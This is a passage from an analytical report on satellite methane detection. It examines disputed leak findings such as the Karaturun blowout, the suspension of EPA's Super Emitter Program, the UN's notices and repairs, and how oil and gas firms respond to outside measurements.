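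A firm can pay another group to reanalyse the original image, which doesn't weaken as evidence over time. A patch identified as methane is probably not gas if it also appears in images from other dates or doesn't point downwind. The new analysis will often give a different emission rate too, since expert teams commonly differ by 30% to 50%. That difference could be enough to overturn a finding of 130 kilograms an hour, but is unlikely to overturn one of 2,000.

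### The Karaturun blowout

Kazakhstan's worst methane leak shows how far a firm can take a denial against very strong satellite evidence. On 9 June 2023, workers were lifting a drilling tool from well 303 in the Karaturun East field when a mixture of gas and water burst out and caught fire. The blast left a crater that made the fire hard to fight, according to Interfax's *Kazakh oil producer Buzachi Neft fined $1.1 mln for pollution*. The fire burned until 25 December.

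The European TROPOMI instrument first clearly detected the methane on 21 June. In October, Erik Arends of SRON, the Dutch space research institute, told the Kazakh news outlet Vlast (2023) that there was little doubt the leak was continuing, although clouds blocked the view on some passes. The French company Kayrros estimated the rate at 35 to 107 tonnes an hour. Vlast (2024) reported that researchers later published plumes recorded on different days by four higher-resolution instruments (PRISMA, EMIT, EnMAP and GHGSat).

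The operator, Buzachi Neft, denied that any substantial amount of methane had leaked. It argued that the satellite images probably showed clouds of hot vapour. It said the well was producing mostly water, and that the little methane in the mixture burned off harmlessly in a fire that reached 650°C. The ecology ministry took a similar position and told the public there was no risk.

The vapour argument needed an answer, because water vapour also absorbs shortwave infrared light and a large fire can distort a methane map. Instruments that record hundreds of bands can tell water vapour from methane, since the two absorb at different wavelengths. Steam would also have had to cause the same error in several instruments of different designs on different days. The argument about burning fails because burned methane turns into carbon dioxide and water, so any methane the satellites detected downwind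 had not burned.

The company could have made a better argument about the size of the leak. Korzhumbekova reports in *Buzachi Neft Began Paying 2.2 Billion Tenge Fine for Massive Methane Leak* that experts put the total at 127,000 tonnes. Over 200 days, that averages about 26 tonnes an hour, which is below Kayrros's range. Both figures could be right, because the rate probably varied a great deal, but a firm that admitted the leak could have questioned the researchers about the difference.

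The authorities' findings were less consistent than the satellites'. The regional ecology department measured excess methane and other pollutants in the air, according to Kazinform's *Buzachi Neft to face fine of KZT350mln over major methane leak*. Yet in March 2024 the deputy ecology minister, Zhomart Aliyev, told a briefing that the accident had released combustion by-products and no "pure methane". An inspection in January found pollutants in the soil but no further methane in the air. Satellite images had contradicted the company for months, but three observations that January also showed that the leak had stopped, according to Luis Guanter of the Polytechnic University of Valencia in the BBC's *Company fined over massive Kazakhstan methane leak*.

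Inspectors also found that the company had drilled the well in May 2023, although its permit was for 2024, according to The Times of Central Asia. Aliyev put the fine at more than 500 million tenge, but the regional prosecutor's office later said that the company had paid 362 million (about $770,000). In September 2024, a court in Almaty also ordered the company to pay more than 2.2 billion tenge (roughly $4.7 million) in damages. It paid the first instalment in December.

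Buzachi Neft's denial failed, but it is unclear how much the satellites contributed. Officials described the fine as a penalty for excess pollution that their own staff had measured on the ground, and press accounts of the judgment don't give the evidence behind the damages. The denial was also unusually easy to check. The leak lasted 200 days, so satellites could test the claim dozens of times, and a burning crater left no doubt about the source or the operator. The same denial from a firm accused over a half-hour release is much less likely to be disproved.

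### No ruling on the satellite evidence

No court is known to have decided whether a satellite detection of methane is reliable enough to prove a violation. The Almaty judgment comes closest, but it may have rested on other evidence.

Few firms have a reason to take a finding to court, partly because a notice demands an investigation, which is cheaper than a lawsuit. Regulators have little reason to go to court either, since an inspector's reading at the site is easier to defend there than a map made from reflected sunlight. EPA's reviews of error claims could have produced a set of decisions on what counts as proof, but the suspension stopped new notices in July 2025.

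### Can a firm examine the model?

A firm that wants to test a finding may not be able to get the data and software behind it. The American rule requires the notifier to show EPA its survey records, which are much fuller than the notice, but doesn't require it to show them to the accused firm. Notifiers can also mark parts of their applications as confidential business information.

How easily a firm can check a finding depends on the satellite. Anyone can download the Sentinel-2 image behind a UN notice and run the published retrieval method on it. A firm accused on the basis of GHGSat data would have to buy the images, and GHGSat uses its own software to turn the raw measurements into a methane map.

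While analysts make the final decision, a firm contesting a finding needs the methane map, the wind data, the plume's outline and the earlier images far more than it needs the machine-learning model's internal settings. If an agency began to send alerts automatically, the model would matter more, because its output would be the finding and its error rate at similar sites would be central to the firm's defence.

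Due process in American law requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something they are entitled to. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems weaken both protections. People can't respond to a decision if they don't know which facts and rules the computer applied, and officials who review the decision tend to trust the computer. Programmers can also change a policy by accident when they translate it into code. Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output.

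American courts have sometimes accepted part of this argument. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers proceed with a due process claim against their school district, which had scored them with a private company's secret algorithm, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. But those teachers could lose their jobs, while a methane notice only requires a firm to investigate and perhaps embarrasses it. The Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that damage to reputation alone does not trigger the constitutional right to a hearing.

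Holding a hearing first could also let a leak continue for months. A leak of 500 kilograms an hour would release about 1,080 tonnes of methane during a three-month procedure, while checking a valve takes a day. It therefore makes sense to require the investigation at once and keep the hearing for the penalty. Publishing the firm's name immediately is harder to justify this way, because it doesn't stop the leak any sooner once the firm is investigating. If a firm files a claim of error with evidence, EPA could withhold its name until the claim is decided and give it the notifier's survey records for the day in question. The drawback is that for up to three months, neighbours could see the plume on the map but not the name of the firm disputing it.

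## What happens after a firm is notified?

Many firms never answer, and confirmed repairs are rare. About half of the companies that Carbon Mapper notified in 2026 replied, and 12% of the UN's alerts got a response in 2025. The UN has sent notices about 458 oil and gas sources and has documented six leaks that ended permanently afterward. The true number of repairs is probably higher, because outsiders can rarely confirm that an intermittent leak has been repaired.

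| | Notices | Replies | What operators reported | Repairs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Emitter Program, January to July 2025 | "Relatively few", according to EPA | On EPA's website, event by event | No total from EPA | No total from EPA |
| Carbon Mapper's own notices, January to October 2026 | 460, in 13 states | About half of recipients | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| UN system | 2,776 detections from 458 sources, January 2024 to February 2026 | 12% in 2025 | In the six repaired cases, mostly faulty or worn equipment | Six in the first 20 months |

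### Seven months of the American program

The Super Emitter Program required every notified operator to send a signed report, so it should have produced the best record of what firms find. But it had a certified notifier for less than seven months. EPA's *Third-Party Certifications* dates the paperwork for the first notifier, Carbon Mapper, to 2 January 2025, and the agency stopped the program on 31 July. *Don't Let Third Parties Call Out Your Super Emitters*, a blog post by Qube, which sells continuous monitors, counts seven events that Carbon Mapper reported after flights near Bakersfield, California, on 9 and 10 January. EPA notified one operator there on 21 January. If that notice came from the same flights, it took 11 or 12 days to reach the firm.

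EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Data Explorer* still lists the notices and the operators' replies. A count of replies by outcome (a leak, a permitted release, nothing found, or somebody else's site) would be useful, but EPA gave none when it explained the postponement. EPA's *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance* (2025) refers only to "relatively few" notices, so even a full count would be weak evidence of how firms in general respond.

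EPA said the program had been hard to run. A notice is supposed to name the operators near a plume, but EPA's guidance asks for the names only "if available", and the notifiers had left them out. EPA's staff had to identify each operator themselves, which was slow, and the agency worried about accusing the wrong firm. It also expected many more notices if it approved cheaper technologies such as satellite sensors. This implies that it had not yet approved any satellite, so the federal record probably contains no satellite detections.

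One notice went to a renewable fuel refinery in Bakersfield. The plume came from the refinery, but EPA thought the program was not meant for that kind of plant, where short releases are typical. The rule gave EPA no discretion to withhold a notice for that reason, or because the site had already received one about the same event.

These difficulties are real, but one refinery and a handful of notices are weak evidence that the program could not work. A critic made much the same point during the comment period. EPA replied in its *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025) that its experience running the program justified the delay. It also said it couldn't estimate the delay's effect on emissions because it lacked data on the events, though the operators' reports would have supplied some of that data.

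### What a reply rate measures

Carbon Mapper sent its 460 notices in 2026 to companies that had no duty to answer under the suspended federal program, and half of the recipients didn't respond. According to Colman and colleagues, Carbon Mapper's chief executive, Riley Duren, blamed this partly on the states, which offer very different incentives and punishments and often lack staff. He also said that the absence of a national policy didn't help. One company may have received many notices, so the number of notices answered may not be 230.

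The UN's 12% response rate is not directly comparable with Carbon Mapper's much higher one, because Carbon Mapper writes to the company, while the UN system writes mainly to 24 national and nine subnational governments. A reply to the UN may therefore depend on several people in turn. If, hypothetically, a ministry passed on half of the alerts, operators answered half of those, and the ministry forwarded half of the answers, the UN would receive replies to 12.5% of its alerts. A low rate can therefore occur without unusual hostility from firms.

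The way the UN counts replies could matter as much. It sent notifications for an average of about six detections per source found by MARS-S2L. If it calculates the response rate per alert, the rate would be only about 16% even if every government replied once about each source.

Even a perfectly counted reply rate would reflect firms' legal duties and staffing as well as their trust in the findings. A firm that believes a notice may replace the valve and never write back because no law requires a reply. A firm that thinks the notice is wrong has good reason to reply, to clear its name. A small producer with nobody to read the email won't reply in either case. A rising reply rate could therefore mean that firms trust satellites more, or only that a state hired more inspectors.

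California would make the best comparison because, as Colman and colleagues note, it has the only American enforcement regime that uses satellites, which gives operators there a legal reason to respond. A researcher could compare how often one company replies in California and in a state without such a rule. The company's staff and its opinion of satellites would be roughly the same in both places, so most of the difference would come from the law. Duren's figure can't be used this way because it is a single average for 13 states.

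### Six confirmed repairs

The UN's record is more useful for studying repairs than for studying replies to its notices. After a notice goes out, a case manager follows up within a few days and asks the operator or government to complete a form describing the event. Analysts then check later images of the site. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues describe six persistent leaks that ended after this process in the first 20 months, from January 2024 to August 2025.

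| Country | What the operator found | What ended the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Emissions from a gas disposal facility | Action by the operator; emissions stopped on 14 October 2024 |
| Libya | Gas from tanks of oil-based drilling mud | The company reused the mud |
| Yemen | A failed casing deep in a well | Permanent shutdown on 13 April 2025 |
| Kazakhstan | A faulty valve | Replacement on 7 April 2025 |
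| Argentina | A separator fault in cold weather, which sent gas to a storage tank | Repair on 9 June 2025 |
| Turkmenistan | Worn pipelines between wells and a gas collection point | Repairs after a third round of notices in June 2025 |

The causes were ordinary, and several were cheap to fix. The Libyan site was previously unknown, and the UN found it by running the model over more than 300 oil and gas facilities in the country. None of the six operators said the detection was false, but the developers chose these cases because they ended in a repair, so they don't show how many notices are wrong.

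Repair times varied widely. The Argentine operator fixed its separator two days after the plume that prompted the notice. In Kazakhstan, the model detected nine plumes between 19 July and 22 August 2024, averaging 2.3 tonnes an hour, and the valve was replaced more than seven months after the last one. If the valve leaked at that rate throughout those months, it released about 12,600 tonnes.

A leak in Yemen shows why a firm's own report of a repair isn't enough. NASA's EMIT instrument first detected the leak, at the Kamil field, in August 2022, and analysts later found 130 plumes in older Sentinel-2 and Landsat images going back to January of that year. The UN notified the country only after the authorities named a contact in December 2024. The operator halted production and tried to repair the well, but each time satellites showed that the leak had returned. It eventually closed the well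 permanently. By then the site had released an estimated 19,000 tonnes of methane in a year.

Six repairs among 458 sources is 1.3%, which surely underestimates how often notices lead to repairs. The 458 include sources that the UN first sent notices about after August 2025, when the count of repairs ended. A firm may also have fixed its leak without filling in the form, and later images can't confirm a repair if the release was short. Still, the UN sent notices for an average of six detections per source, which suggests that a first notice often doesn't end the emissions.

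### Hassi Messaoud

The largest of the six repairs was at Hassi Messaoud, an oil and gas field in Algeria. A gas disposal facility there had been emitting methane since at least 1999. Researchers published satellite images of the releases in 2021, and the releases continued for another three years.

The UN began sending notices based on MARS-S2L detections in June 2024, and Algeria named officials to receive them. UN staff presented the case again at a training in Algeria, and the officials promised to investigate. Emissions stopped on 14 October. The national contacts and the operator both wrote in their response forms that they had acted because of the notices, and operators repeated this in public at the UN climate conference the following month.

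Mateo-Garcia's team estimates that the site had been releasing 27,500 tonnes of methane a year. They averaged the emission rates from the 2024 images, about 3.1 tonnes an hour, and multiplied by the hours in a year. Over 20 years, that much methane warms the climate as much as driving about 484,000 American cars for a year. Over 100 years, the equivalent is about 167,000 cars, because methane leaves the air much sooner than carbon dioxide. The satellites pass at about the same time each day, so the annual total depends on the facility having emitted just as much at night.

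Later images showed no plume, which is good evidence that the fix worked at a site like Hassi Messaoud. The source had been emitting almost every time it was observed, and the ground is bright desert, where the model finds more than 80% of visible plumes. If the facility had still been leaking at its old rate, the chance of three clear images in a row with no detection would have been below 1%, assuming the misses were independent. The images can't show that emissions fell to zero, because Sentinel-2 and Landsat often miss leaks below about two tonnes an hour. A leak of 500 kilograms an hour could have continued undetected.

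The timing suggests that detection alone wasn't enough to stop the leak, which had been in the scientific literature for three years. It ended four months after somebody sent formal notices to a named person and kept asking. This is one case, in a country whose government chose to cooperate, but something similar happened in Yemen once it had a contact.

### When the firm finds nothing

A firm that investigates and finds nothing may be reporting accurately even if the notice was correct, because leaks can be intermittent. Suppose a regulator sends 200 notices, 180 for real leaks and 20 for false detections, and each real site leaks 15% of the time. If every firm sends a surveyor once, three weeks later, the surveyors will see gas at about 27 sites and nothing at the other 173. Only 20 of those 173 firms, about one in nine, received a false notice.

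Industry could therefore cite an 86% rate of "nothing found" replies as proof that satellites are unreliable, even when 90% of the notices were right. Campaigners could make the opposite mistake and treat the same replies as evasion.

Real leaks may be even harder to find afterwards than this example suggests. *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026), the paper on the 2024 flights over New Mexico, counted more than 500 super-emitting sources. The aircraft saw 300 of them on several days, and only 18 emitted throughout. Cusworth's team also cites a study of two compressor stations in New York State where super-emitter releases lasted 30 minutes on average, though a significant minority lasted more than five hours. A firm that learns of a half-hour release two weeks later can find the cause only if someone recorded it.

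A reply of "nothing found" with no further detail could also mean that a worker tightened a valve on a routine round without knowing about the plume, that the leak was a neighbour's, or that the search was careless. The reply becomes informative when the firm says what it checked. Evidence that its flare stayed lit, its tank hatches stayed closed and nobody emptied a pipe that day gives analysts a reason to look at the image again. At the sites on UCLA Law's list of persistent plumes, where satellites saw emissions on at least half of their passes, repeated surveys that find nothing would suggest that something else is wrong, perhaps the location.

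It is also hard to confirm by satellite that an intermittent leak has been repaired. If a model detects 80% of plumes and an unrepaired source emits 15% of the time, each cloud-free image has an 88% chance of showing no detection. It takes 24 such images in a row to bring the chance of missing the leak below 5%. With a satellite pass every two days, that means about seven weeks of cloudless skies. For a source that emits all the time, two images are enough. This is probably a large part of why all six of the UN's confirmed repairs were at persistent sources.

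### Plumes missing from New Mexico's records

Firms also make routine reports to state regulators, which show what they disclose before anyone notifies them of a plume. The New Mexico study by the campaign groups Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project found that only 2% of satellite-detected plumes at sites with air permits matched these reports, and 10% at sites that report venting and flaring.

*Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks* (2026), a story from the Santa Fe radio station KSFR, summarised the comparison by saying that few of the leaks had been reported "as required". The comparison doesn't show that, because some of the releases may not have needed a report. The groups also have a stake in the result. *New Mexico Super Emitter Program Would Hold Oil & Gas Accountable* (Ceballos, 2026), published on Earthworks' blog in November, argued for a state program modelled on the federal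 one.

Even so, it would take a great many short, lawful or misattributed releases to fully explain an overlap as low as 2% or 10%. The groups also published their full dataset, so a firm that disagrees with an entry can check it.

The study is also relevant to the federal debate. EPA wants to abolish the Super Emitter Program partly because it believes other practices already give operators timely information about large leaks. If that were generally true in New Mexico, more of the plumes would probably appear in operators' reports. Perhaps the operators didn't know about the leaks, which would weaken EPA's argument. If they knew and didn't report them, the state would still need outside detections, but for a different reason. EPA's argument would be strongest if most of the releases didn't have to be reported, and maintenance logs could show how many were exempt.

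The campaigners' 16 months of satellite data led to the study's 121 facilities. Carbon Mapper (2025) linked more than 1,380 plumes to about 529 facilities, more than four times as many, after 13 days of flights in 2024 over the area that produces 98% of New Mexico's oil and gas. Most of the leaks found from the air were between 50 and 500 kilograms an hour. Aircraft can detect smaller leaks than satellites can, so most leaking sites in the state would never have received a notice based on satellite images alone.

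Undisclosed releases can harm neighbours as well as the climate, because gas from a well often carries other pollutants. Big Gas Polluters modelled 29 methane events and estimates that nearly 37,000 people in two New Mexico counties may have been at risk of unsafe exposure to benzene, which causes cancer. The groups behind it did not measure benzene in the air people breathed.

### Did the notices cause the repairs?

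Counting leaks that stop after a notice will make almost any program look successful. A site gets a notice because it was leaking when the satellite passed. If a regulator notifies 100 sites that each leak 15% of the time and checks each one again a month later, about 85 will not be leaking, even if every firm ignored its notice.

To measure the effect of the notices, the regulator would need to compare notified sites with similar leaking sites that received no notice. If 90 of 100 notified sites had stopped leaking a month later, compared with 85 of 100 sites without notices, the notices would have stopped leaks at about five sites in every hundred. None of the counts from EPA, Carbon Mapper or the UN includes such a comparison, so they don't prove an overall effect on emissions.

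The individual cases are stronger evidence than the totals. The Algerian source had emitted for at least 25 years, or about 75 periods of four months. If it had been equally likely to stop in any of them, the chance of it stopping in the four months after the first notices was little more than 1%. This somewhat overstates the evidence that the notices worked, because UN staff picked the case afterwards from hundreds of sources, a few of which would stop soon after a notice by coincidence. But the operator also said that the notices were the reason, which makes coincidence unlikely.

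A proper test wouldn't have to leave leaks running for long. A notifier could send a randomly chosen half of its notices at once and the rest three weeks later, then compare the two groups just before the second batch went out. The test should exclude the largest leaks, because a leak of 500 kilograms an hour releases about 250 tonnes in three weeks if nobody stops it.

The UN could check, without delaying any notice, whether national contacts help end leaks sooner. Countries named their contacts at different times, so its analysts could use images they already have to compare how long leaks lasted in each country before and after its contact started work. Comparing countries with each other could mislead, because governments that name a contact early may be the ones that would have fixed their leaks anyway.

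## Do regulated firms trust the findings?

Oil and gas firms seem to trust methane measurements enough to use them on their own sites. They are less willing to accept measurements from outsiders, and least willing to let anyone use them to penalise or embarrass a firm. The same firm might send out a crew the day its own contractor reports a plume, complain when a campaign group reports that plume, and go to court if a regulator fines it.

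Most of the evidence comes from what firms buy and ask regulators for, and some comes from people who sell them measurements. None of it comes from a representative survey of operators, so it can't show what share of firms holds each view.

### Using the data on their own sites

Some large oil companies pay for satellite data that no law requires. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), whose members include several of the biggest, has run campaigns that use satellites to look for methane plumes and has passed the findings to local operators. The first was in Iraq in 2021. OGCI's online library also lists the 2022 blind test in Arizona, in which Sherwin and colleagues found that 55% of emission estimates fell within 50% of the metered rate. The entry carries a standard disclaimer, so the listing is only weak evidence of endorsement.

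Firms also pay for aerial surveys. Peter Roos founded Bridger Photonics, which finds methane with laser sensors on aircraft. In *MEMTS Q&A*, an interview in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, he says operators at first wanted detections reliable enough to justify sending a ground crew, but many now want a full account of their emissions by type of equipment so they can prevent leaks.

A firm needs much less confidence in a detection to send a crew than a regulator needs to impose a penalty. Suppose a leak of 500 kilograms an hour would run for another week if nobody looked for it. The firm would lose 84 tonnes of gas, worth about $13,000 at $3 per thousand cubic feet. If a crew visit costs $1,000, it pays for itself on average whenever the chance of finding the leak is above about 8%. Only 13% of unchecked MARS-S2L flags at new sites are correct, but even that would be enough to justify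 a visit. A regulator seeking a fine has to show that its allegation is more likely true than not, so a firm can reasonably act on a detection and still reject it as proof of a violation.

A firm tracking its own progress can also tolerate errors that would matter to a regulator. Roos suggests that a firm trying to cut emissions by about 20% a year needs measurements with an uncertainty of about 20%. If one estimate is typically off by 40%, averaging four independent estimates reduces the uncertainty to about 20%. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, but estimates that are always 50% too high will still show the correct percentage fall from one year to the next. The same bias would make a leak of 80 kilograms an hour appear to exceed the American threshold of 100.

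Bridger's chief scientist, Mike Thorpe, raises two technical doubts in the interview. One is that tests in favourable conditions can misstate performance in the field by large factors. This doubt applies to the blind tests of methane satellites, which took place in bright desert at a known spot. As a remedy, Roos would prefer an independent party to release metered gas during ordinary surveys without telling the surveyors, though he concedes that this may be impractical on a large scale. Oil companies are well placed to help, because they have the gas and the sites.

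Thorpe also doubts what he calls the "gold nugget theory", the belief that finding the very largest leaks captures nearly all the emissions. Less sensitive instruments miss small leaks, and blurry ones can merge several small leaks into one large one. Crews also end up looking for short releases that have already stopped. Bridger sells sensitive aerial surveys, so Thorpe has a commercial reason to say this, but the sensor study that put the super-emitters' share at 10–20% supports him. But his doubt is about how much satellites miss, so it doesn't help a firm that has received a notice about a large leak.

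Terminology adds to the confusion. According to *A framework for describing and classifying methane reporting requirements, emission sources* (2024), the term "methane monitoring method" has no accepted definition. Two firms can both say they monitor their sites by satellite, even if one has weekly images that can detect emissions as low as 100 kilograms an hour and the other has free images that can only detect emissions of two tonnes an hour or more.

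### Accepting measurements from outsiders

Producers' associations asked EPA in 2023 to vet outsiders' findings before they could bind a firm. The final rule gave EPA that role, but objections continued. The American Exploration & Production Council (AXPC), which represents independent drillers, told EPA in May 2025 that the Super Emitter Program strained resources and had "seemingly no transparency", according to records described in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), an investigation reprinted by the website Resilience.

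The transparency complaint has some merit, because a firm contesting a notice has few written rules to rely on and no right to see the notifier's records. EPA could fix both problems without ending the program, but AXPC recommended abolishing it.

Environmental groups agree that transparency matters, and they ask firms for it too. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) argues that governments, investors and the public will trust measurement programs only if the programs are open about everything from their methods to the publication of results. But an anonymous source who works on measurement for oil companies told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that companies are "very reluctant to embrace transparency". This is only one person's account, though the source has little to gain from criticizing clients.

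Operators are also often wary of numbers that differ from their own expectations, according to Roos's interviewer at JPT, who chairs the methane section of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. He asked Roos how a measurement campaign could seem like a partnership rather than an audit. Roos recommended showing operators anonymised results from the same basin in advance, so that they know what is typical.

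A regulator could easily copy this by publishing typical results for a basin before it sends its first notices. But it couldn't copy the partnership between a firm and its contractor, because the contractor works for the firm, keeps the results private and can lose the next job. A regulator's findings are useful to the public largely because the firm doesn't control them.

Firms' objection to publicity is harder to separate from their objection to outsiders. Antoine Halff, who co-founded Kayrros, told Colman and colleagues that some companies had pushed back against what they saw as "naming and shaming" when somebody identified emissions around their operations. Kayrros identifies emissions in this way, so Halff knows the complaints at first hand but is also a target of them. Roos, whose customers include the firms, says sensational claims create animosity and can lead to poor decisions.

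In November 2026, the industry's own journal published Keller (2026), in *Guest Editorial*, on how new organisations are expanding methane monitoring and using the data. Its subtitle begins "Spinach in Your Teeth", an image for an embarrassment that other people notice first. The metaphor fits only when the detected emissions are real.

Campaigners reply that naming firms is one of the few sanctions left. Marcelo Mena-Carrasco, who runs the Global Methane Hub, which funds work on methane, told Colman and colleagues that researchers now know which companies are responsible and can hold them to account. This is a good argument for naming a firm over a large, persistent source, but a weaker one for a single plume. A publisher can answer much of the objection to naming by waiting for repeated detections and printing the firm's reply beside the image.

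### Accepting penalties

AXPC had earlier distinguished between accepting the detections and accepting their consequences. In May 2024 the group told EPA that the Super Emitter Program served "an important function" but shouldn't "trigger mandatory actions" such as repairs and reports. It also raised concerns about the legal risk to firms. Under that approach, operators could choose how to respond to a leak detected by satellite.

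A year later AXPC recommended ending the program. If EPA kept it, the group wanted it to resemble Natural Gas STAR, a voluntary EPA program in which, according to Santarsiero, very few firms have ever taken part. Methane detection's error rates hadn't worsened in between. The change of administration is the most likely explanation, because abolition had become a realistic request. Some of AXPC's members may have soured on the program once notices began, but EPA sent few notices.

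The American Petroleum Institute (API), the largest oil and gas trade association in the United States, welcomed EPA's October 2026 proposal. Its policy chief, Dustin Meyer, said the group looked forward to "a more workable approach" that would give firms regulatory certainty and continue to reduce emissions. In his statement to Colman and colleagues, Meyer did not question whether satellites can find leaks.

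Riley Duren of Carbon Mapper told the same reporters that visibility is no longer the problem, and he partly blames weak incentives for firms' failure to reply. Industry groups often answer that voluntary programs are enough, but a 2017 email from a BP executive, which a congressional investigation published in 2024, undercuts that argument. The executive wrote about the first meeting of The Environmental Partnership, API's voluntary program to cut emissions, and hoped it would help to "stave off future regulation". One email can't show why every member joined, and a program with that purpose could still cut emissions.

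Firms also argue that they have a financial reason to fix leaks, since they can't sell leaked gas. *‘And Not Much More’*, an investigation by Fieldnotes, a group that monitors the industry, rejects this for the most productive American oilfields. Many wells there make their money from oil, and there may be no way to get the gas to a buyer. EPA says in its October fact sheet that connecting every oil well to a gas sales line isn't possible in all producing areas. Where gas can't be sold, the $13,000 in the example above falls to zero, and a detection brings the firm only costs unless a penalty or bad publicity makes the leak expensive.

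The dispute in Europe is also about the rules' consequences. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a one-year delay to the rules on monitoring and reporting methane, and let countries suspend penalties. The European Parliament then voted for a three-year delay. The industry had campaigned for a delay, arguing that the rules could raise prices or cut supply during the energy crisis that followed the war in Iran. The Commission has said that the rules threaten neither. Jutta Paulus, a Green member of the Parliament, told Colman and colleagues that the market has enough compliant gas to supply the EU twice over.

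Halff sees large companies losing interest in voluntary measures too, such as certifying that their gas comes from low-emission sources. He attributes this to uncertain markets and worries about energy security. Satellites improved over the same period, so better measurement evidently isn't enough to make firms want the results.

### EPA's reasons for ending the program

EPA explained in *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* that, for its proposal, it reviewed information from those who had petitioned it to reconsider the 2024 rule and took account of later conversations with industry. Fieldnotes counted at least 38 discussions of methane rules between EPA staff and oil and gas companies or their trade groups in the administration's first year. Fieldnotes said that some of the people it described disputed its account of their aims, but none refuted its facts.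 Cuadros (2026), in *EPA to Loosen Methane Rules, Boosting Pollution From Oil and Gas Wells*, reported that a former lobbyist for a company known for buying low-output wells now holds a senior post at the agency.

EPA's stated reasons changed slightly during October. In a press release on 7 October, EPA (2026) cited serious legal concerns and said the program was neither necessary under the Clean Air Act nor effective. The EPA fact sheet of 27 October repeats the legal concerns and the doubt about necessity but replaces the claim about effectiveness with the argument that other practices already alert operators to large leaks. Neither summary mentions false detections.

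EPA didn't explain the legal concerns in either summary. Opponents of the 2024 rule have argued that the Clean Air Act doesn't let the agency hand part of its enforcement work to private groups. Supporters can point out that notifiers have no power to enter a site, order a repair or seek a fine, and that EPA decides whether to forward each notice. A court could side with the opponents even if every notice were accurate, because they dispute who may act on the information.

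The claim that the program isn't effective has very little support, because EPA had no good way to tell from less than seven months of notices whether it worked.

Firms do survey their sites and some buy monitoring, so a better question is whether the program is necessary. The answer depends on how many large leaks those practices miss. New Mexico's records list few of the plumes that satellites detected there, which is some evidence against EPA's view that the program is unnecessary.

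EPA's concern for small producers has little to do with super-emitters. The fact sheet says that about 783,000 of the country's 990,000 wells, or 79%, are marginal, and that families own many of them. "Marginal" commonly means producing no more than 15 barrels of oil a day or the equivalent in gas, 90,000 cubic feet. That much methane comes to about 1,700 kilograms a day, or 72 an hour, so a single marginal well couldn't sustain a leak at the super-emitter threshold of 100 kilograms an hour even if all of its gas escaped.

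A family could still receive a notice, because gas that has built up in a tank can escape faster for a while and some sites have several wells, but this should be rare. Studies that Cuadros cites attribute roughly half of the sector's methane but only 6% of its oil and gas to low-output wells, so these wells do matter for the climate. But finding their leaks mostly takes ground surveys or sensitive aircraft, and objections about the burden on those wells concern other parts of EPA's package.

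### Keeping the reporting program but weakening its measurements

Industry's conduct over a separate federal rule is a cleaner test of trust, because outsiders play a smaller part in it. Large emitters must report their emissions each year to EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Oil and gas firms report under Subpart W, which long relied on emission factors. An emission factor is an average leak rate for one type of equipment, which a firm multiplies by the number of pieces it owns. The method misses a hatch left open, because the average is based on normal operation.

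EPA revised Subpart W in 2024, as Congress had directed, to make firms count sources they had previously left out, including super-emitter events. A Stanford-led study that year estimated that American oil and gas facilities emit on average three times what EPA estimates, so reported emissions were likely to rise. According to Santarsiero, an energy analyst had told a private trade meeting in 2023 that the revision would be a "major PR headache", because firms would have to explain to investors why they had not reported these emissions before. One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' figures would rise four to ten times. Another put the increase at roughly 16% in 2026. Both could be right if most firms see small changes and a few see very large ones.

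When EPA proposed to abolish the reporting program in 2025, API, AXPC, ExxonMobil, Shell and the American Gas Association (AGA) asked it not to. API praised the program's "high quality data". In January 2025, AGA, which represents gas utilities, had written to the incoming administration that its members rely on the figures to show investors and customers how far they have cut emissions. In the same letter, AGA asked EPA to loosen Subpart W. API met EPA officials about the rule at least four times in 2025.

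The companies weren't unanimous. Continental Resources, oil billionaire Harold Hamm's company, wanted to eliminate the program, while the Ohio Oil and Gas Association wanted to make it voluntary.

Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told Santarsiero that oil companies will always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules. The record fits that explanation, but it also fits others. In its letter, AGA asked for wider use of advanced measurement technology as well as for emission factors that companies derive themselves. A utility that has replaced its old pipes may reasonably believe that a national average overstates its leaks. The Independent Petroleum Association of America objected mainly to how the rule defines a facility and to what it would cost thousands of small producers to prove that they fall below the reporting threshold.

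There is also a fair technical objection to putting super-emitter events into annual totals. A yearly figure needs a duration as well as a rate, and one overpass gives almost no information about duration. If a firm has to assume that a half-hour release lasted for weeks, its reported emissions will be far too high. The best answer is more frequent measurement, since going back to emission factors would drop the event from the total altogether.

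Campaigners care more about having a common standard than about any one method. Edwin LaMair, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, argued that clear, enforceable rules keep the data consistent even while people dispute individual estimates. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that without such rules American exporters would be at a disadvantage, because foreign buyers would want proof from somewhere else. In 2025, EPA staff worried that estimates from outside groups would lack the transparency and peer review of the government's own inventory. AXPC made a similar complaint about outside notifiers.

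### Errors or exposure

One way to tell whether an objection is about errors is to ask if it would remain once every detection was correct.

| Objection | Who made it | Would it remain if every detection were correct? |
|---|---|---|
| EPA should vet outsiders' findings first | Producers' associations, 2023 | Mostly not |
| Firms can't see how the program works | AXPC, 2025 | Partly |
| Replying takes too much time and money | AXPC, 2025 | Partly, since lawful releases would still need replies |
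| A notice shouldn't force a firm to repair or report | AXPC, 2024 | Yes |
| Publicity shames firms | Some companies, according to Halff | Yes |
| Reported emissions will rise | Analyst at a trade meeting, 2023 | Yes |
| The program lacks a legal basis and isn't needed | EPA, 2026 | Yes |

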